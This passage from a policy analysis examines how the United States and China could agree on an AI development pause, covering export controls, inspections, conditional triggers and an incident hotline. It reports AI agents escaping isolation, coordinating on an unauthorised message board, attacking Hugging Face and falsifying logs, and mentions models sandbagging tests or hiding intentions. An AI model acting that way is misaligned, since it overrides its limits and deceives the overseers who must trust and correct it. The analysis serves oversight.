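The United States and China can hardly make believable threats against each other, but threats against a weaker state are more believable. MIRI argues in a forum post that a coalition led by the two could restrain other countries even if not every country joined. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Members would also supervise their own data centres, so that non-members could not rent the computing power they were unable to buy. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres already applies a similar idea to Chinese customers.

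Countries that joined the agreement would get access to supervised computing for beneficial uses. Poorer members would also get technical help and support with the cost of monitoring, which is hardest for small economies to bear. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services, trade restrictions and, if they moved towards superintelligence, cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of their hardware. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it then tried to race towards superintelligence.

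This offer would attract a government that wants AI for hospitals or schools. It would appeal less to one that hopes to profit from having the strongest model, since the agreement forbids that. MIRI notes that a company in such a country would collect the profits if it succeeded but would not have to pay for a catastrophe elsewhere.

**States with large data centres.** Export controls do little against a country that already has the chips. Malaysia, for instance, has gigawatts of data-centre capacity. American companies own part of this capacity and could switch that part off on Washington's orders, but the Malaysian government could seize the buildings.

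MIRI expects the stock of chips outside the coalition to shrink as they wear out and become obsolete, but this may take too long to help. At the yearly failure rate of 0.45% found for Nvidia chips, about 96% would still work after ten years. At ten times that rate, 63% would. The chips would also become obsolete more slowly than usual, because the draft agreement bans research on better ones. The coalition therefore has to recruit the countries outside it, as MIRI says. It would have some leverage, since most of them depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

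A company could move its researchers to a country that had not signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025, as saying that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. A group that small could travel on one flight and take a model's weights with it.

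The agreement would forbid citizens of member states from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere. Researchers who broke the rule could face arrest, though probably only if they came home or visited another member state. Paying researchers to stay in their home countries may work better. In 1994 the United States and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

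Without chips, a relocated laboratory could not train a frontier model quickly, but many advances in algorithms take only a few chips to develop. The greater danger is therefore that exiled researchers would publish better algorithms, which would make hidden chips everywhere more useful.

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its published weights. Zhao points out that the original developer then has little control over it, so safeguards have to cover every product and system that uses a copy.

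Published models also provide a starting point for further training. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B with 1% of its original training compute would take 5 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's draft would require permission for a run of this size, but it would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and these could finish the run in 72 days at 50% of peak speed. Such fine-tuning is unlikely to produce superintelligence, but it could remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill. The risk would grow with each stronger model that companies published before the agreement began. A ban on publishing the weights of frontier models would therefore have to come before the pause, and Chinese companies would give up more because they rely more on open release.

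### Does a pause need every country?

The answer depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today and a country outside the coalition has 1,000. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the country could complete the run just as quickly with its 1,000 chips after about two years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, that would take only one year. Algorithms would improve more slowly if the coalition's research ban worked, because the country would then have to make most of the discoveries itself. MIRI thinks that would take a country with little compute many years.

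A pause of a year or two could therefore begin with only the United States, China, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and the few others with very large data centres. For a pause of several decades, nearly every country would have to join, or the members would have to remain willing to attack those that refused.

Russia would be the most awkward of the smaller AI powers to leave out of a pause, because its nuclear weapons protect it from force. But it has little AI industry to give up, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in its position might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects. A pause that stopped both leading powers would remove the fear of those projects, so Russia might be easier to recruit than a country whose economy depends on data centres.

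MIRI offers North Korea as an example of how the world can punish a state that pursues a forbidden technology, but North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway. It would have a harder time getting AI chips, because it could produce plutonium in its own reactor, while even China cannot yet build the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

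## Agreeing in advance or during a crisis

Neither government has the laws, inspectors or chip records that a pause would need. They could prepare these now, or wait for an accident that frightens both of them into acting. An agreement made in advance can include careful checks, but politicians would have to accept its drawbacks before voters had seen the danger. Public support would be greater during a crisis, but negotiators could use only the tools, records and laws that already existed.

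Scher and colleagues want governments to have the terms ready for when leaders become alarmed enough to adopt them. They also think delay is risky, because AI may begin to speed up its own development, hardware may spread, and the chip supply chain may lose the bottlenecks that make monitoring practical.

### What takes time to prepare

A company can stop a training run within minutes and save the unfinished model so that training can resume later. Arranging a way to prove to a rival that the run has stopped takes much longer. The times below for counting chips and passing legislation are rough guesses.

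| Preparation | Likely time | Substitute in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline count of chips | Months, if owners must declare them | Visits to large sites that satellites have found |
| Tested inspection tools | One to five years for most | Inspectors inside laboratories, or chips switched off |
| Trained inspectors | About half a year | Engineers and nuclear inspectors with little training |
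| Legal powers | Months or years in Congress | Emergency orders and companies' consent |
| Definitions and triggers | Unknown | Arguments between leaders while the incident continues |

Without a baseline count, an inspector who finds 40,000 chips in a building can't tell whether another 5,000 left the night before. Public records are a poor substitute because they rarely show which building holds a chip.

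Engineers also need to know what their tools should prove. Amodo's examples include proving that a cluster is running only finished models, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Some tools can check several such claims and others only one, so the company wants governments and AI developers to say which matter most. Amodo builds this equipment and would profit from early orders, but the request is reasonable.

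The INF Treaty gives some idea of how long it takes to train inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, the United States set up an inspection agency the following month, and inspections began in July 1988. Those inspectors were looking for missiles specified in a detailed treaty. AI inspectors would also have to recognise a training job, which the operator could disguise.

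Definitions may be the hardest part to settle during a crisis, because each government would be tempted to choose the one that put the other at fault. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", the term used in the Chinese state-media post of August, and widening it over time.

### A pause with an agreed trigger

In a conditional agreement, both governments would decide beforehand which event starts a pause, what each side does first, and how long the pause lasts. Companies would train AI models as usual until that event happened. Such an agreement should be easier to sign than an immediate halt, because a government that thinks the event unlikely would expect to give up very little.

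Both sides must be able to recognise the trigger for a pause quickly. "Loss of control" is too vague, and if the trigger were a test result, developers could train a model to do badly on the test so that their work could continue. A better trigger might be that AI agents break into outside computers without authorisation and their developer cannot show within 48 hours that it has stopped every copy. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. It began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

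The agreement must also settle who can declare that the event has happened. Suppose each government would recognise a real emergency 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of years, independently of the other. If both have to agree, they respond to

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of real emergencies, and false alarms almost never stop anyone. If either can start the pause alone, they respond to

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%,

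but a false alarm interrupts training about once every ten years. The real difference would be smaller because both governments would look at much of the same evidence. A compromise would let either government start a short standstill but require a joint decision to extend it. Each might get only one such call a year, so that the follower could not keep interrupting the leader.

### The first 30 days of an example

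Imagine that the two governments have agreed to these terms:

- Either government can start a standstill of 14 days. If a joint technical panel confirms the trigger, the standstill lasts for 90 days in total.
- Clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents may serve customers but may not train models.
- Each side keeps ten inspection teams ready to travel, and a list of the other's large clusters.

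At 50% of peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 90 days. That is about as much as DeepSeek-R1 took to train, so small laboratories could continue useful work, but nobody could legally complete a frontier run.

Now an American company discovers that its agents have escaped from a test and are running on rented servers in several countries. Some have entered the network of a Chinese hospital.

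| Day | What happens | What the two sides need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company tells an American agency, which warns Beijing | A reporting duty and an incident channel |
| 1 | Beijing calls a standstill, and both governments order companies to save their models and stop training | Legal powers and a list of clusters |
| 3 | Inspectors reach the largest sites and check that groups of chips can no longer train together | Visas and trained teams |
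| 7 | Inspectors ask to see a random sample of chips, and the company gives the panel its records of the escape | Serial numbers and rules on confidential data |
| 14 | The panel confirms the trigger, so the standstill continues | A definition and a standard of evidence |
| 25 | American teams finish their first visits to China's large sites | A baseline count |
| 30 | The governments review the company's repairs and decide whether to end early | Conditions for restarting |

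The day 25 date for the Chinese sites assumes that China's recorded stock of 1.12 million H100-equivalents is spread across 112 sites with 10,000 each. Ten teams starting on day 3, each spending two days at a site, would need about 22 days to inspect them all. Inspections would take longer if the chips were spread across smaller clusters. Chinese inspectors would have far more American chips to check and might have to choose sites at random.

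Preparation matters most at the start of the pause. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that kept training until inspectors arrived on day 3 would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the two sides had no list of clusters and took 60 days to agree on one, the same cluster could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much. Even with a list agreed in advance, inspectors would miss undeclared chips. A hidden cluster of 17,000 H100s could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 30 days.

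An agreed trigger would also give companies a reason to conceal any incident that might activate it, and to start large training runs early if they thought a pause was near. A conditional agreement is useless if the first unmistakable event is the catastrophe itself, which could happen if a capable model hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Anyone who thinks this is likely should prefer limits that start now.

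### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that a visible disaster may be the only thing that creates the political will for a pause. There are small signs of this in the United States. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of handing society over to AI. But she is only one member of Congress, and the July attack did relatively little visible harm.

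Terms agreed early may also address the wrong danger. Most proposals for a compute pause limit training, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, after they had been trained. A cap on new training runs would not have stopped them that week, but rules on how companies isolate and monitor their agents might have. Negotiators who waited until 2026 could learn from the attack.

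But in a crisis, negotiators also tend to focus on the danger that has just appeared. If they had written an agreement in August 2026, they would probably have concentrated on agents that break into computers, and might have included little about biological weapons or AI that improves its own successors. A sensible compromise is to prepare the parts that almost any agreement would use, such as chip counts and inspection rights, and leave the exact limits open.

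### What earlier crises produced

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a scare that led to cooperation. As Ruhl recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to send urgent messages to Moscow by telegraph, and a messenger collected them from the embassy. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line in June 1963, and their leaders later used it during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises.

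In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final negotiation took less than two weeks, but diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958. They had repeatedly failed to agree on inspections of suspected underground tests. Moscow offered two or three a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. The crisis may have made the governments more willing to sign, but it did not resolve their dispute over inspections.

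A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By 26 September, governments were signing a convention that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross a border. They could work this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and states would be equally tempted to exempt military AI from a pause.

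A hotline set up in advance may still go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart to keep the dispute from growing. Beijing refused as a protest, although the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

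Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings so that contact becomes a habit before an emergency. Their model is the two countries' long-running talks on military safety at sea, and they find that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some value in talking. Even regular talks can be interrupted, as when China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

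In the two crises that led to agreements, states quickly settled on terms that somebody had already drafted or that were easy to check from outside. The AI equivalents would be notification of accidents and perhaps a halt to the construction of very large data centres. A ban on training inside existing data centres is more like the ban on underground nuclear tests, which took decades of further work.

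### From the July attack to an incident channel

Something similar happened in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations.

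On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security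 efforts* (August 2026).

These pauses show that a frontier company can stop important work within weeks of a scare, without a treaty or a new law. But each company decided what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and a rival had no way to check. The Center for American Progress notes that both companies spoke in favour of coordinated pacing, but neither formally paused development as a whole.

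The two governments moved more slowly. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with an agreement to create the reporting system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) contains no limit on training, research or chips, but it includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

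Eleven weeks passed between the start of the attack and the agreement on a channel. The Chernobyl convention took five months and the 1963 hotline took eight, but those came with terms, while the governments have so far only promised to set up the AI channel. The attack was only one cause of the agreement. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to begin a dialogue, and Ruhl had proposed an AI hotline two years earlier. The governments again adopted an idea that was already available and demanded little of them. No draft of mutual limits was as close to being accepted by both.

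Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. If he is right, another incident of the same size would probably not produce limits either.

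### How the incident channel could work

Neither the US nor China has published rules for the proposed hotline. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report, describes two possible uses. One government could warn the other about a rogue AI it had detected anywhere in the world, or explain that one of its own systems had done something that might look like an attack.

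Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two countries can warn each other about AI incidents, both need rules that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before they tell each other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He expects that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

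Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His threshold would produce fewer messages, but it might leave out the Hugging Face attack, which would have been useful to discuss. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents are easier to report because the government can present itself as a fellow victim. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

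The reporting duty should cover victims as well as developers, and begin when a company suspects an incident. If developers had been required to report within a day of learning that their own agents were responsible for the July attack, Washington could have informed Beijing on about 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. If victims had also been required to report within a day of learning of a break-in, the first notice could have gone out by 17 July, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

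Early reports will often be wrong. VOA cites a Reuters account that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even an honest company might pass on false information. A useful first message would list the affected systems, describe the measures under way and state how sure the sender is, with corrections to follow. Companies will also hesitate to write anything down if it may be used against them. State attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI over the attack. Legislators may have to limit how courts can use a company's first report.

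The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the plan's weaknesses. This matters because companies hold most of the evidence. Confidentiality is the other difficulty, since a report on how an agent escaped might reveal a flaw that the other government could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

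Chinese officials have some reason to worry about this. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defends US-China AI talks as a way to see where Chinese AI is going and to understand its vulnerabilities, and she mentions exploiting them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to report as little as possible.

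A channel for reporting accidents could later help two countries carry out a pause. The officials who run it would already know whom to call, and the definition of a reportable incident could become the first draft of a trigger for the pause. But a trigger would require both countries to stop training, whereas a country that receives an accident report only has to stay calm.

### Bessent's speech and the November talks

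In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue more definite tasks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared test methods could eventually help define a trigger, but he did not propose one or mention limits on development.

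Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account, from Xinhua as quoted by Rediff (2026), contains only a general reference to human control.

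If Beijing confirms it, the understanding would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it does not define "major," and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts formally as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

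Afterwards, Trump went a little further than Bessent. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He rejected any rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, which a halt to frontier training might well do. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that America must stay ahead. The November talks therefore added a possible rule about the use of AI and a vague promise of regulation, but still no limit on development. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

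### How a crisis could make agreement harder

A frightened government may look for someone to blame before it knows what happened. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although the best-known attack of 2026 came from an American company's agents. American agencies had also said Beijing was probably aware of the distillation campaigns they described in September. An official with these beliefs might mistake an accident for a Chinese operation and retaliate. Beijing could make the same mistake about an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital.

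Public accusations also make it harder to back down. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a veteran American diplomat, describes how earlier talks turned into airings of grievances. A serious accident would give both delegations more to complain about. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Such cooperation is easier to arrange before an accident has harmed people in either country.

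The second danger is that the government whose company caused the accident would know most about it and would have reasons to keep it secret: embarrassment, lawsuits, and the chance that the records might reveal a valuable capability. Radiation detectors abroad exposed the Chernobyl accident, but neighbouring countries have no equivalent way to detect an AI that has escaped inside a closed military network.

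A rival might also exploit the halt. By the simple catch-up formula used earlier, a leader that is six months ahead and stops alone loses about one month of its lead in 30 days and about two and a half in 90. A government could therefore accept the risk of starting a standstill before inspectors arrived, as in the example above, but it would need evidence that its rival was also holding back before agreeing to extend it. Later in a long pause, when both sides have more chips, the leader would lose more of its lead over the same wait.

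The rival could gain much more if the escaped agents had copied a model's weights to servers on its territory. Its laboratories could study or keep training a frontier model that they would otherwise have had to steal, while the company that built it was forbidden to continue. A conditional agreement could require each government to hand over or delete such copies, but neither could prove that it had kept none.
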